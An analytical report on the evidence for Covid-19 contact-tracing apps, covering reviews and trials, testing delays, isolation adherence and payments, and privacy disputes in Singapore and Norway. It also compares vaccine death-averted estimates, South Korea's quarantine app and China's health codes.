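A systematic review collects all the studies that meet stated criteria and judges their quality, so that nobody can pick only the most favourable result. Reviews of contact tracing have found many models and very few experiments. *Automated and partly automated contact tracing* (2020) reviewed the early evidence but covered only 15 reports, whose results could not be combined. In *Comparative effectiveness of contact tracing interventions*, Pozo-Martin, Beltran Sanchez and colleagues (2023) rejected 63 studies as too weak. Of the 78 they kept, 66 were mathematical models, 12 were observational studies and none was an experiment.

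More recent work has not changed this picture much. *The role of digital tools and emerging devices in COVID-19 contact tracing* (2024) includes 24 models and 13 studies of real populations, most of which collected data at a single point in time. *Mobile Apps for COVID-19* (2024), a review of other reviews, rates a 2021 review of the apps' effectiveness as low quality.

In *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, Ashcroft, McSwiggan and colleagues (2025) judged the evidence on nearly every measure to be weak. They included only two studies of the NHS app, both based on models. One simulated an app in Glasgow, and the other examined how far back in time the app's warnings should reach. The review does not include the estimates of 284,000, 594,000 and 1 million averted cases, so it is not a verdict on them. But its general objection to models also applies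 to the modelling estimates, because a model can show what would follow if its assumptions were true but cannot establish that a measure worked.

In the newest review, *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing to Reduce Transmission of Infectious Diseases*, Nunns, Febrey and colleagues (2026) looked more broadly at contact tracing for any disease that could cause an epidemic, and excluded models. They found 86 studies and concentrated on the 55 with a comparison group observed at the same time. Only five of the 55 were about Covid-19, and none tested an app that warned people by Bluetooth. Their overall conclusion was that the evidence for contact tracing is inconsistent, so good evidence is lacking for human tracers as well as for apps.

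Two of the five studies examined a technical error that kept about 16,000 positive cases in England out of the tracing system for several days in the autumn of 2020. The error was unrelated to how careful those people were, so it was close to an experiment on human tracing. Fetzer and Graeber found that areas with more delayed cases later had more infections and deaths. Findlater and colleagues found that contacts of the delayed cases were about as likely to be infected as other contacts.

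These results can both be true, because an area can have later infections that a study of immediate contacts would miss. Reviewers disagreed about the quality of the study by Findlater and colleagues, which Nunns and colleagues rated as weak and Ashcroft and colleagues rated as high.

### Was there ever a randomised trial?

There was one randomised trial of a tracing app, in Cameroon, but the app did not work like those in Europe and North America. People registered with it, and if they tested positive it sent their details to the tracing service. Staff then interviewed them, and the system automatically texted their contacts. Researchers randomly assigned groups of people to this system or to ordinary manual tracing. Nunns and colleagues, who rated the study as strong, report that it found no difference in how many cases each method detected. Replacing some of the tracers' paperwork with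 software therefore did not help to find more cases there, but the trial did not test whether anonymous Bluetooth warnings prevent infections.

Spain tested its Bluetooth app on one of the Canary Islands in July 2020, using simulated infections. About 33% of people adopted the app, and it detected 10% of the potential cases, according to *A methodology for evaluating digital contact tracing apps*. That is close to the 11% maximum given by the adoption-squared rule, which is good evidence that the rule works outside a model. But the experiment couldn't measure how many infections the app prevented, because nobody had the virus.

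A randomised trial of a national app would have been difficult, though probably not impossible. Assigning individuals at random would not have worked well, because each warning also protects people who don't have the app. Researchers would have had to randomise whole areas and accept some error from people travelling between them. Britain did run randomised trials on whether contacts could take regular tests instead of staying at home.

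The October 2020 update was probably the best opportunity for a randomised trial. The NHS app already asked users for their postcode district, so the health service could have lowered the warning threshold in a random half of local authorities for a few weeks. The difference in cases between the two halves would have shown the effect of the extra warnings, without any assumption about how people responded to them. The trial would have needed no more personal data than the app already collected.

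## Why did the apps depend on testing, trust and support for isolation?

A contact-tracing app could only warn people. It could prevent infections only if infected users took a test and reported the result, and the contacts it warned stayed at home. Those steps depended on laboratories, employers, benefits offices and public trust in the government, none of which a software developer could control.

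### Four links multiplied together

Multiplying four numbers gives the share of an infected person's contacts who isolate because of an app. The values below are illustrative and do not describe any particular country.

| Link | Illustrative value | Contacts remaining out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Both people use the app | 0.25 | 250 |
| The infected user takes a test and reports the result | 0.40 | 100 |
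| The app correctly detects the contact | 0.70 | 70 |
| The warned contact isolates | 0.50 | 35 |

The result is 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.035, so 3.5% of contacts isolate. The 0.25 comes from squaring 50% adoption, which is higher than most countries achieved. If adherence rises from 50% to 90% and nothing else changes, 6.3% of contacts isolate. If nobody isolates, the result is zero, however many people have the app and however well it measures distance.

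The app and the social measures are complements because their effects multiply. Suppose engineers double the number of contacts whom the app correctly warns, from 70 to 140. This leads 35 more people to isolate if adherence is 50%, and 63 more if it is 90%. Support for isolation also achieves more when the app is better. Raising adherence from 50% to 90% adds 28 isolating contacts if the app warns 70 people, and 56 if it warns 140.

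The product also shows which improvements would help most. In this example, perfect Bluetooth detection would raise the result from 3.5% to only 5%, while perfect adherence would raise it to 7% and perfect testing and reporting to 8.75%. Much of the early argument about the apps concerned Bluetooth and privacy protocols, but a government with these figures could have gained more by improving its testing centres.

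The calculation treats the links as independent, which they are not. Careful people are probably more likely to install an app, take a test and stay at home, so multiplying averages for the whole population may give too low a figure. But someone who would lose a week's pay by isolating has a reason to avoid the test and delete the app. A strict isolation rule can therefore improve compliance with isolation while reducing testing and app use.

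### Tests that came too late

Time matters too, because isolation prevents only infections that haven't happened yet. Suppose a contact is infectious for six days and equally so on each. If a warning arrives after two days, isolation can prevent two-thirds of that person's onward infections. If the laboratory takes two days longer, isolation can prevent only one-third, even though the app has worked in exactly the same way.

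Kretzschmar, Rozhnova and colleagues (2020) modelled this problem in *Impact of delays on effectiveness of contact tracing strategies for COVID-19*. They found that cutting the delay before a positive test reduced transmission more than any other improvement they considered. If three days or more passed between first symptoms and the test result, even the most efficient tracing strategy could not bring R below 1. The model assumed that people were already keeping some distance from one another.

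England's testing system was under heavy strain when the NHS app launched in late September 2020. In the week to 14 October, only about 15% of people tested in person received their result within 24 hours, according to official Test and Trace statistics. For the first few days after the launch, users could not enter a positive result from an NHS hospital laboratory, because the app accepted results only from the main community testing programme.

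Many people with symptoms never took a test. Smith, Potts and colleagues (2021), in *Adherence to the test, trace, and isolate system in the UK*, analysed 37 surveys from March 2020 to January 2021. Of the respondents who had recently had a cough, a fever or a loss of smell or taste, only 18% said they had requested a test. Some fell ill in spring 2020, when the public could not easily get tested, but the figure was still only 22% in the last survey. Most people with these symptoms probably had another illness, but if an infected person mistook Covid-19 for a cold and didn't get tested, the app could not alert their contacts.

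France's StopCovid app, launched in June 2020, was an extreme example of an app that warned few people. Three weeks after the launch, the minister responsible reported 1.9 million downloads, but only 68 people had used the app to report a positive test, and it had warned 14 others. There was little infection in France that month, and fewer than 3% of the population had downloaded the app, so by the adoption-squared rule it would cover fewer than one contact in a thousand. Faster phones or better distance measurements would have made almost no difference.

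### How many people isolated

British surveys give very different adherence figures, mainly because they covered different groups. In the surveys that Smith and colleagues analysed, 43% of people with symptoms said they had isolated fully, rising to 52% in the last survey. The Office for National Statistics surveyed people in England who had tested positive in early 2021, and 86% reported following the rules throughout. Among contacts whom Test and Trace had told to isolate, about nine in ten did.

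The ONS respondents knew that they or someone near them had the virus, and had usually received a phone call about it. From 28 September 2020 they also had a legal duty to isolate, with fines starting at £1,000. These are good reasons to expect higher adherence. But the ONS surveyed only people whom tracers had reached and who agreed to take part, and some may not have wanted to admit to a government agency that they had broken the law. The true figure for this group was probably below 86%, but could still have been much higher than 43%.

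Neither figure measures what people did after the app warned them. The legal duty to isolate did not cover these warnings, because the app did not identify its users and nobody could check whether they had obeyed. Wymant and colleagues therefore had to assume a figure for compliance. The privacy protections made people more willing to install the app, but they also prevented officials from finding out whether it worked.

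Money and circumstances seem to have affected whether people isolated more than willingness did. Atchison, Bowman and colleagues surveyed about 2,100 British adults in March 2020, just before the first lockdown. Nearly nine in ten said they were willing to isolate for a week, but the odds of saying they were able to were less than a third as high for people in the poorest households as for those in the richest. Smith and colleagues later found lower adherence among people who were in financial hardship, had a dependent child or worked in a key sector, and among men and younger people. People commonly went out to shop for food or medicine, or because they felt better.

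Each of these obstacles calls for a different remedy. A supermarket worker may need sick pay, while a parent needs somebody to take the children to school, and a person who lives alone may need someone to deliver groceries. A campaign about the importance of isolation will not help them much if they already agree.

### Paying people to stay at home

Richard Machin, a social policy researcher, examined Britain's isolation payments for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). He found "clear evidence" that people's ability and willingness to isolate depended on their finances. About two million of the lowest-paid workers in Britain had no right to statutory sick pay. Many had jobs in care, hospitality and leisure that they could not do from home.

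At the end of September 2020, England introduced a £500 payment for people on low incomes who would lose earnings by isolating. Treasury officials calculated that this was £35.71 a day over 14 days, or 82% of the National Living Wage. An earlier pilot in parts of Lancashire had offered £13 a day. Machin recalled that only 12 or 13 people claimed it, and he considered the amount inadequate.

The payment and the NHS app appeared within days of each other, but the app at first had no link for claiming the money. Users needed a code from a contact tracer to apply. This defeated much of the purpose of an automatic warning, because low-paid users who received one still had to wait for a tracer. People warned only by the app could not claim in England until December 2020. Machin agreed with the Inquiry's counsel that the lack of a link was a failure.

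Even people who could apply might not get the money, or might get it too late. Councils refused many applications, and about a quarter or more of councils ran out of funds early on. Applicants in England and Wales had no way to ask for a review. Some payments took over four weeks to arrive. In Scotland, more than half of the claims in January 2022 took longer than 28 days to process. Money that arrives a fortnight after isolation ends is little help to a worker whose rent is due during isolation.

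The closest thing to a comparison of payment amounts comes from Wales, where the government raised its isolation payment from £500 to £750 in August 2021. More than half of surveyed recipients of the £500 payment said they had lost income by isolating, compared with just under a quarter of those who received £750. The research was small and relied on self-reports, but it suggests that £500 often didn't cover the income people lost.

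Baroness Hallett, who chairs the Inquiry, asked Machin whether there was hard evidence that the increase had improved adherence. "Not that I've seen," he replied. Wales raised the payment everywhere at once, and nobody collected monthly figures that could link payments to isolation or infections. Welsh spending shows only that the scheme reached a larger share of residents than England's did. Wales paid about 111,000 people, or roughly one resident in 28, while England paid about 570,000, or roughly one in 100.

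Evidence from other countries supports paying people to isolate, though none of it comes from a trial of such payments. In an Israeli survey by Bodas and Peleg in early 2020, 94% of adults said they would obey an instruction to isolate if the state made up their lost wages, compared with 57% without compensation. People often fail to do what they say they will, so it is uncertain how much payment would change their behaviour.

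Pichler, Wen and Ziebarth studied how infections changed when the United States introduced emergency paid sick leave in the spring of 2020. They compared states where workers gained a new right to paid leave with states that already required employers to provide it. The first group had about 400 fewer recorded cases per state per day than expected from the comparison. This evidence is more persuasive than a survey about intentions because it measures infections. However, the states that already had sick-leave laws included several that the first wave hit early and hard, which is difficult to adjust for fully.

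There is strong evidence that poverty prevents people from isolating, but only weak evidence about how much a given payment would help. Machin recommended replacing the earnings of people who were isolating through their employers, as the furlough scheme did for people whose work had stopped. They would also be referred automatically to their local council for practical help, which could include food, medicine and, as in New York's scheme, dog walking.

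A government can also improve adherence by asking people to do less. In the spring and summer of 2021, an English trial by Love and colleagues randomly assigned contacts of infected people either to isolate or to take a rapid test each day and go out if it was negative. When participants became infected, 6.3% of their own contacts caught the virus in the testing group and 7.5% in the isolation group, so daily testing was no worse. The trial doesn't show that testing is as good as perfect isolation, because some people in the isolation group presumably went out. But a parent or a shift worker can take a daily test much more easily than stay at home for ten days. The rapid test was a technological fix in the sense of reduction, and it addressed a step that a tracing app leaves to the user, which is what to do after an alert.

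### Police access in Singapore

Singapore's government launched its TraceTogether app in March 2020. When people worried about surveillance, the minister responsible, Vivian Balakrishnan, assured them in June that the data was "purely for contact tracing". On 4 January 2021 another minister told Parliament that a general law let the police demand the data for criminal investigations. Balakrishnan then disclosed that the police had already tried to use it in a murder case. He admitted he had not thought of that law when he gave his assurance.

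The government changed the app's privacy statement on the day of the announcement, and a month later Parliament restricted police use of its data to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and kidnapping. By then people had already decided whether to join on the basis of an untrue promise, and the law could only limit the breach. Supporters of police access could still argue that few citizens would want the police to ignore evidence about a murderer.

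It is hard to tell how much this damaged the app. More than 70% of residents had joined the programme by January 2021, and participation continued to rise. But the government was making TraceTogether a condition of entry to workplaces, shops and restaurants, so people who had lost trust still needed it. Some could also have switched off Bluetooth or kept the app closed between check-ins without changing the number of registered users. A country with a voluntary app cannot use entry requirements to keep distrustful users.

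In May 2020 Australia's parliament made it a crime to use COVIDSafe data for anything except contact tracing. The law protected people's privacy, but even a trustworthy app depends on testing and support for isolation. It also has to find contacts, which COVIDSafe did badly.

### Why Norway stopped Smittestopp

Norway's first Smittestopp app recorded Bluetooth contacts and the user's location, and stored them centrally. On 12 June 2020 the Norwegian Data Protection Authority announced that it intended to ban the app from processing personal data. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health, which ran the app, stopped collecting data three days later and deleted what it had.

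The regulator objected that the app's intrusion on privacy was out of proportion to its benefit. The virus was spreading very little in Norway by then, too few people used the app for it to do much good, and the institute had not shown why it needed location data when Bluetooth could record contacts. Users who agreed to contact tracing also had to agree to let researchers analyse their movements. In the same week, Amnesty International named the app as one of the most invasive in the world, along with those of Bahrain and Kuwait.

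The institute disagreed, and its director warned that stopping the app would leave Norway less prepared if infections rose. Her concern was reasonable, because an app cannot gain users quickly when a new wave begins. But the legal test compares the intrusion with the benefit at the time. An app with few users prevents few infections, which makes it harder to justify collecting the data. An intrusive design also discourages people from joining, which can weaken the legal case for the app.

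Norway released a new Smittestopp in December 2020 that used the Apple and Google system and no location data. It could not provide the central records that Elmokashfi and colleagues had used. Norway gave up some knowledge of whether its app worked in order to have one that its regulator and citizens could accept.

### The July 2021 notifications

The NHS app for England and Wales had the opposite problem in the summer of 2021. Infections with the Delta variant were rising fast, and the app sent about 690,000 warnings in the week to 21 July, a weekly record. It sent over two million in four weeks, almost a third of the total for its first year. Newspapers called the surge in warnings the "pingdemic". Supermarkets, factories and train companies complained of staff shortages.

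The app sent more warnings because many more people were infected and they were meeting others more often as restrictions ended, not because it had malfunctioned. But the disruption caused by each warning had become easier to see. If 6% of the people it warned were infected, as over its first three months, then about 16 uninfected people were asked to stay at home for every infected person. By July most adults had also received at least one vaccine dose and felt safer, and on 19 July the government lifted most of the remaining restrictions in England.

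Users reacted by deleting the app or ignoring it. In a Savanta ComRes poll that month, about a third of people aged 18 to 34 said they had deleted it, though such self-reports are not always accurate and the poll cannot show how many did so because of the warnings. When users leave, detection falls faster than the number of users, because both people in a contact need the app. If a fifth of users leave at random, the share of contacts the app can detect falls by 36%, since 0.8 × 0.8 is 0.64.

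Ministers made matters worse by disagreeing in public, so users who received a warning could find official support for either isolating or ignoring it. On 20 July a business minister said that the warnings were only advisory and that people and their employers could decide for themselves, which was legally correct. Downing Street responded that it was "crucial" to isolate.

On 2 August the government reduced how far back the app looked for contacts when someone without symptoms tested positive, from five days to two. Two weeks later England stopped requiring fully vaccinated contacts to isolate and advised them to take a test instead. Both changes reduced the number of infections the app could prevent if everyone obeyed it. They may still have been sensible, because a narrower warning can prevent more infections if more people follow it. For example, an app that warns 70 infected people and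 gets 50 to isolate does more good than one that warns 100 and gets 30 to isolate. The narrower warning also keeps fewer healthy people at home.

### People without a suitable phone

The first link leaves out everyone who cannot run the app. The NHS app was for people aged 16 and over, and at launch it ran only on iPhone models from 2015 onwards and on phones with Google's services and a fairly recent version of Android. Apple later extended its system to some older phones. Shortly before the pandemic, Ofcom, the communications regulator, found that only about half of people over 65 in Britain used a smartphone.

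As a rough calculation, suppose that 70% of the population has a smartphone and 28% uses the app, which is 40% of smartphone owners. If only half of a particular group owns a smartphone, but those owners are just as likely to use the app, then 20% of the group uses it. The app can then detect 4% of the contacts between the group's members, compared with nearly 8% in the population as a whole. If the group's members are old, they are also the people most likely to die.

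Some people who own a phone still cannot always use the app. A factory worker may have to leave their phone in a locker, and the NHS advised hospital staff to pause the app while wearing protective equipment. Other people cannot afford data or a new handset, or find the instructions hard to follow. People without the app still benefit when it breaks a chain of infection that would have reached them, but they receive no warnings from it.

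Singapore dealt with part of the problem by giving out TraceTogether tokens, small Bluetooth devices that did the same job without a phone, starting with older people. England had no equivalent, so human tracers remained the main way of reaching people without a suitable phone. A country that cut back on tracers because it had an app would lose the most protection among those people.

### The Module 7 report

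The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its report on test, trace and isolate on 19 November 2026. The report covers all four UK nations from January 2020 to 28 June 2022, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026). The app was a small part of what went wrong. According to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, Britain had a reliable test in January 2020, but its laboratories lacked the coordinated capacity to use it widely, and it stopped most community testing in March. Officials then had little data while the virus spread.

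The Inquiry found that too little financial and practical support had made it harder for people to follow the isolation rules, and that the apps were difficult to access, particularly for digitally excluded groups. It called for a single UK-wide system with reliable financial support and clear communication. Its nine recommendations include local support plans, international border controls and better data collection. Hallett expects governments to carry out all nine and plans to monitor their progress while the Inquiry lasts.

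These findings fit the chain of links well, since better testing, easier access to the app and reliable payments would each strengthen a different link. But Machin had failed to find evidence on how much payments improve adherence, and the Inquiry's judgement about support does not provide it. If governments collect better data next time, they can learn whether £750 keeps more people at home than £500, and whether help with childcare works better than either payment.

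The Association of Directors of Public Health welcomed the idea of a single system but said the national government must develop it with councils and community organisations (De Souza, 2026, *ADPH responds to Covid-19 Public Inquiry Report on Module 7*). The association wants local teams to have data down to postcode level and enough money to support residents. It noted that poor access to current data had made it very hard to monitor what measures were achieving. The request for local data is in some tension with the design of the NHS app, which protected users by giving local officials almost no information about them.

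Machin's preference for a central payment and the directors' emphasis on local knowledge are easier to reconcile. A national payroll system can replace lost wages quickly, while a council is more likely to know which food bank delivers and which residents need an interpreter. Nottingham Trent University's *Financial support and self-isolation* (2026), which describes Machin's contribution to the Inquiry, argues that financial and practical support must both be central to preparing for another pandemic.

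Campaigners were more critical. Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice UK said failures in the test and trace system had led to deaths and demanded that those responsible answer for them. Clinically Vulnerable Families, a group for people at high risk from the virus, had no formal role in this part of the Inquiry. Lara Wong argues in Clinically Vulnerable Families' *Covid Inquiry Modules 6 and 7* that the report missed some of their concerns as a result.

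Unequal treatment had already been an issue at the hearings. *The inequalities we talk about are not a secret*, by Saunders Law, which represented the Federation of Ethnic Minority Healthcare Organisations, draws attention to the system's effect on minority ethnic communities. Machin told the Inquiry that England's official assessment of its isolation payments had found no problems for any group protected by equality law, and he called this "very incomplete". Scotland's assessment had identified particular difficulties for women, young people and disabled people, and explained how its scheme would address them.

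## How did vaccines, quarantine apps and diagnostic algorithms compare?

Vaccines, quarantine apps and diagnostic algorithms differed greatly in how much behaviour change they replaced, required or enforced. A vaccine keeps protecting people whatever they do after the injection. A quarantine app alerts officials when somebody leaves home. Researchers hoped that algorithms would diagnose patients faster than laboratories could.

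### How many deaths did vaccines avert?

The evidence for vaccines is much stronger than for tracing apps because manufacturers tested the vaccines in randomised trials. In the main trial of the Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine in 2020, about 43,000 people received either the vaccine or a dummy injection. In the dummy group, 162 people developed Covid-19, compared with eight in the vaccine group, which gives an effectiveness of about 95%. The volunteers did not know which injection they had received, so differences in how careful they were cannot explain the result.

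A trial cannot show how many deaths a vaccine averted worldwide, and the estimates differ enormously. In *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (2022), Watson, Barnsley and colleagues simulated the epidemic in 185 countries and territories with and without vaccines. In *Global estimates of lives and life-years saved by COVID-19 vaccination* (2024; published in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025), Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues estimated a far lower total for a much longer period.

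| | Watson and colleagues | Ioannidis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 2020–December 2021 | Start of vaccination–October 2024 |
| Deaths averted | 14.4 million or 19.8 million | 2.5 million |
| Stated range | 13.7–15.9 million or 19.1–20.4 million | 1.4–4.0 million |
| Deaths averted before the Omicron variant | Almost all of the above | 1.1 million |
| Effect of vaccines on the spread of the virus | Included | Left out |

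Watson and colleagues give two figures because many countries record deaths poorly. The lower figure is based on officially reported Covid-19 deaths, and the higher on excess deaths, meaning deaths from any cause above the number expected in a normal year. Even the lower figure is about 13 times what Ioannidis and colleagues estimate for roughly the same period.

### Why the estimates differ

Ioannidis and colleagues did not simulate an epidemic. They divided the world's population into groups, mainly by age, and multiplied four numbers for each:

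deaths averted = people vaccinated × share who would otherwise have caught the virus × share of infections that kill × effectiveness against death.

One estimate for people over 70 living at home before Omicron is based on the assumptions that 20% would have caught the virus without vaccination, that 1.8% of those infections would have been fatal, and that the vaccine was 75% effective. Vaccinating a million of them would then have saved 1,000,000 × 0.2 × 0.018 × 0.75 = 2,700 lives. If instead 50% would have caught the virus, 3% of infections were fatal and the vaccine was 90% effective, it would have saved 13,500. Experts could reasonably disagree about each assumption by this much, and together the changes make the estimate five times larger.

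The two teams disagree about all of these inputs. Ioannidis and colleagues suggest that the earlier model assumed too high a death rate, especially among the elderly, and used effectiveness measured soon after vaccination, before protection had faded. The number of infections may matter just as much. *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year* (Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues, 2026) reused Watson's simulations and reported that vaccines averted 1.5 billion infections that year. Under Ioannidis's assumptions, only about 480 million of the people who had a dose before any infection would otherwise have caught the virus by November 2021. Many of them had been vaccinated for only a few months by then, so the lower figure is not absurd.

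Leaving out the vaccines' effect on spread explains little of the gap between the estimates. Watson and colleagues attributed 79% of the deaths averted to direct protection of vaccinated people, so counting only direct protection would still leave their higher estimate at about 15.5 million.

Some regional estimates suggest that 2.5 million is too low. *Evaluation of Effectiveness of Global COVID-19 Vaccination Campaign* estimates that vaccines averted more than 1.5 million deaths in just 12 countries before mid-November 2021, which is above Ioannidis's 1.1 million for the whole world. A study cited by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that vaccines saved almost 450,000 lives in England and over 25,000 in Scotland by March 2023. That would be nearly a fifth of Ioannidis's world total, in two countries with less than 1% of the world's population. Both have old populations and vaccinated early,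 but it is hard to believe that they account for so large a share. These regional figures are also estimates and could be too high.

There is also good reason to think Watson's figures are too high. The team assumed that the virus would have had the same opportunities to spread without vaccines as it did with them. Britain, for example, reopened in the summer of 2021 because most adults had been vaccinated. In the simulation without vaccines, it reopens anyway and a great many people die. The government would surely have kept restrictions for longer, and frightened people would have stayed at home. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to predict such responses, so their narrow ranges leave out one of the largest uncertainties.

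The same assumption has the opposite effect for countries like New Zealand, which kept the virus out while vaccinating people. Transmission there stays low in the simulation without vaccines, so vaccines appear to have done little, even though New Zealand could not have reopened safely without them.

The true number of deaths averted by vaccines probably lies between the two estimates, both of which are far larger than any estimate for a tracing app. Kendall and colleagues credited the NHS app with averting 9,600 deaths in its first year. The figure for vaccines in England is almost 50 times as large, though it covers a little more than two years.

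### What the vaccines replaced

Without vaccines, the world would probably have had more lockdowns and fewer deaths than in Watson's simulation. Vaccines saved lives and also let people meet again, and a count of deaths averted cannot properly measure both benefits. Benjamin and colleagues found that the vaccines cost $79.4 billion to develop and deliver, and that the savings in health care and lost work were about ten times that, not counting the value of the lives saved. They note that their economic estimates also leave out the value of relaxing restrictions.

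Vaccines replaced restrictions mainly by making infection less dangerous, and were less good at stopping the virus from spreading. Suppose one person with the Delta variant would infect six others if nobody had immunity or took precautions. A vaccination programme that halved transmission would reduce that number to three, and behavioural measures would still have to prevent more than two-thirds of the remaining infections for the epidemic to shrink. But if the vaccine also prevented 90% of deaths among infected people, the same number of infections would cause 100 deaths instead of 1,000. Governments that lifted restrictions in 2021 were accepting more infections because each one had become much less likely to kill.

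Vaccines replaced behavioural responses in the sense that they reduced how much people had to do. After two vaccination appointments, most people could stop doing things that had disrupted their lives for over a year. Each warning from a tracing app, by contrast, gave users something more to do.

### What the vaccines did not replace

Behavioural measures were the main protection against Covid-19 until vaccines became available, and they remained necessary for months afterwards. Developing and approving a vaccine usually takes 10 to 20 years, but Britain gave its first dose outside a trial on 8 December 2020, about 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* says that the more infectious Alpha variant spread rapidly in late 2020, and that the four governments of the UK did not act until infections were critical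 and a return to lockdown seemed unavoidable. England's third national lockdown began in January 2021, four weeks after the first vaccination. More than 60,000 people in the UK died with Covid-19 in the first four months of the vaccination programme.

Restrictions and vaccines complemented each other during this period. The prospect of a vaccine made each month of distancing more valuable, because a person who avoided infection in December might be protected by March rather than simply catching the virus then. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* also concludes that Britain's inadequate test and trace system made a national lockdown more likely, so a better system might have spared people some of the time they spent in lockdown waiting for a vaccine.

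The Inquiry published its report on vaccines and treatments, Module 4, on 16 April 2026. In *Module 4 Chair’s Statement*, Hallett calls the vaccines a success story of the pandemic and attributes this to decades of earlier research, strong clinical science and a government willing to pay for vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. She also credits the temporary taskforces and regulators who worked alongside the companies. Britain gave about 132 million doses in 2021, which required a great deal of work from institutions even though each patient had to do little.

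Hallett writes that "vaccines alone are not enough". They may not work against every germ or suit every person, so she wants governments to invest in treatments as well. Her main example is dexamethasone, a cheap anti-inflammatory drug that had saved an estimated 22,000 lives in Britain and a million worldwide by March 2021. Hospital staff give it to people who are already seriously ill, so it requires even less of the public than a vaccine does, but it doesn't keep people out of hospital.

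Uptake was high but uneven. By July 2021, almost 87% of adults in England had received at least one dose. Inquiry figures reported by Tonkin (2026) in *Praise for Covid vaccine roll-out* show that, in late June 2021, 96% of White British people aged 50 and over had received a first dose, compared with about three-quarters of Black African people and two-thirds of Black Caribbean people in that age group. The vaccine was free and worked the same way for all three groups. Hallett found that many people who declined it worried about its safety, that false information online added to that worry, and that distrust of authority was also an important cause.

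England responded to low uptake partly by compulsion, making vaccination a condition of working in care homes in November 2021 and dropping the rule the following March. According to The Independent's *Urgent work needed to rebuild trust in vaccines after pandemic, ministers warned* (2026), the Inquiry concluded that the requirement was a "political" decision and was not led by clinical advice. Hallett's recommendations rely on persuasion and help. She wants campaigns designed with local networks, better monitoring of what raises uptake, and a more generous scheme for the small number of people harmed by a vaccine. She argues that the state should look after these people because it asks the public to accept vaccines partly to protect others.

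Vaccination rates differed between countries more because of supply than because of trust. By December 2021 about 69% of people in high-income countries were fully vaccinated, compared with less than 4% in low-income countries. Watson and colleagues estimated that vaccines averted about 66 deaths per 10,000 people in high-income countries and fewer than three in low-income countries. Poor countries had fewer deaths to avert per person because their populations are younger, but this explains only part of the gap. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, aimed to cover 20% of people in poorer countries by the end of 2021. If every country had reached that level, vaccines would have averted 45% more deaths in low-income countries. Reaching the World Health Organization's target of 40% would have more than doubled the number of deaths averted there.

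This first year fits Woodhouse and Sarewitz's "law" about technology and inequality. In May 2025, World Health Organization member states adopted an agreement meant to share vaccines more fairly in the next pandemic. A few months later, the American government cancelled about $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the type that reached people first in 2020.

### South Korea's quarantine app

Quarantine apps were meant to check that people stayed at home when the law required it, so people still had to change their behaviour.

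South Korea's interior ministry launched its app in March 2020. A person who had been in contact with an infected patient, or who arrived from abroad, had to remain at one address for 14 days. The app worked as follows:

1. The user registered the address and agreed to share the phone's location.
2. A local official took charge of the case.
3. The user reported any symptoms through the app twice a day.
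4. If the phone left the area, the app alerted both the user and the official.
5. The official telephoned or visited, and could call the police.

Under the law behind the app, anyone who broke quarantine from April 2020 risked up to a year in prison or a fine of 10 million won, then about £6,500. Some people went out and left their phones at home, so later that month the government introduced electronic wristbands for people caught breaking quarantine. Those who refused one had to finish their quarantine in a government facility at their own expense.

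South Korea also made isolation easier. Local governments delivered food and other supplies, and a person living alone could receive about 450,000 won (£300) towards living costs, while families could receive more. Britain at first offered nothing comparable to people warned by the NHS app.

Officials said in early April 2020 that they were catching about six people a day breaking quarantine, out of some 37,000. The figure leaves out anyone who went for a walk without the phone and was not noticed, so compliance may have been less impressive than it suggests. It also does not show whether people stayed in because of the app, the telephone calls, the possible prison sentence or the groceries. South Korea recorded about 900 Covid-19 deaths in 2020 without a national lockdown, compared with more than 70,000 in Britain, which has a slightly larger population. But South Korea also tested widely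 from the start and traced contacts using bank-card and phone records, and its public readily wore masks, so only an unknown part of the difference was due to the app.

The New York Times reported in July 2020 that an engineer had found flaws in the app that let outsiders see users' names and locations and tamper with their records. The government said it had fixed the flaws.

Staffing limited how many people South Korea's quarantine app could cover. When the Omicron variant arrived, the country expected well over 100,000 new cases a day, and in February 2022 it stopped using the app and moved the officials who monitored it to other work. The software could probably have handled a hundred times as many users, but local governments could not find enough officials to respond to that many alerts.

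### China's health codes

China used phones to control movement on a far larger scale. The city of Hangzhou introduced its health code in February 2020 with the technology company Alibaba, and hundreds of other cities soon had their own. Residents entered their identity number, recent travel and symptoms. The system combined these with official records and displayed a coloured square:

- Green let the holder move about the city.
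- Yellow usually meant seven days of isolation.
- Red usually meant fourteen.

A guard or shop assistant checked the code's colour at the entrance to a station, market or block of flats. By 2022 many cities also required a recent negative test, sometimes from the previous 48 hours, before a code allowed entry, so the code enforced testing as well as isolation.

Codes did replace one kind of behaviour change, because a city that might otherwise have kept everyone at home could let people with a green code go to work. The Oxford group originally made the same argument for contact-tracing apps. The burden fell on people with yellow and red codes, who had no choice about it.

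In the best-known attempt to measure the effect of health codes, Kairong Xiao, an economist at Columbia University, compared 322 Chinese cities that introduced them at different times. He found that the codes reduced transmission and helped local economies recover. A model based on these results produced an estimate of more than 200,000 lives saved. The different starting dates make this stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison. However, the cities introduced the codes within a few weeks of one another, while the epidemic was shrinking and other restrictions were changing. Cities that were ready to launch a code may also have been better organised in other ways. The estimate of lives saved, like those for vaccines, depends on what the model assumes would have happened otherwise.

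The codes needed a large workforce. The government said in early 2020 that about four million community workers were fighting the epidemic in neighbourhoods and villages, where they took temperatures, guarded gates and brought food to people in isolation. Local authorities had emergency powers to close areas and confine residents. The codes helped guards decide whom to stop, but people still had to staff the gates.

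People often did not know why their health code had changed or how to correct a mistake. The New York Times found in March 2020 that the software behind an early version of the system appeared to share information with the police. In June 2022 officials in Zhengzhou gave red codes to 1,317 customers of rural banks that had frozen their savings. Many of these customers planned to protest, and they had no infection that would have justified a red code, so this was a misuse of a system built for public health. The authorities later punished five officials. In Ren (2020), *Digital Technologies Will Not Save Us From The COVID-19 Pandemic*, the anthropologist Susan Erikson says that even if American apps for reporting people who broke distancing rules look neutral, the police who act on the reports may not be.

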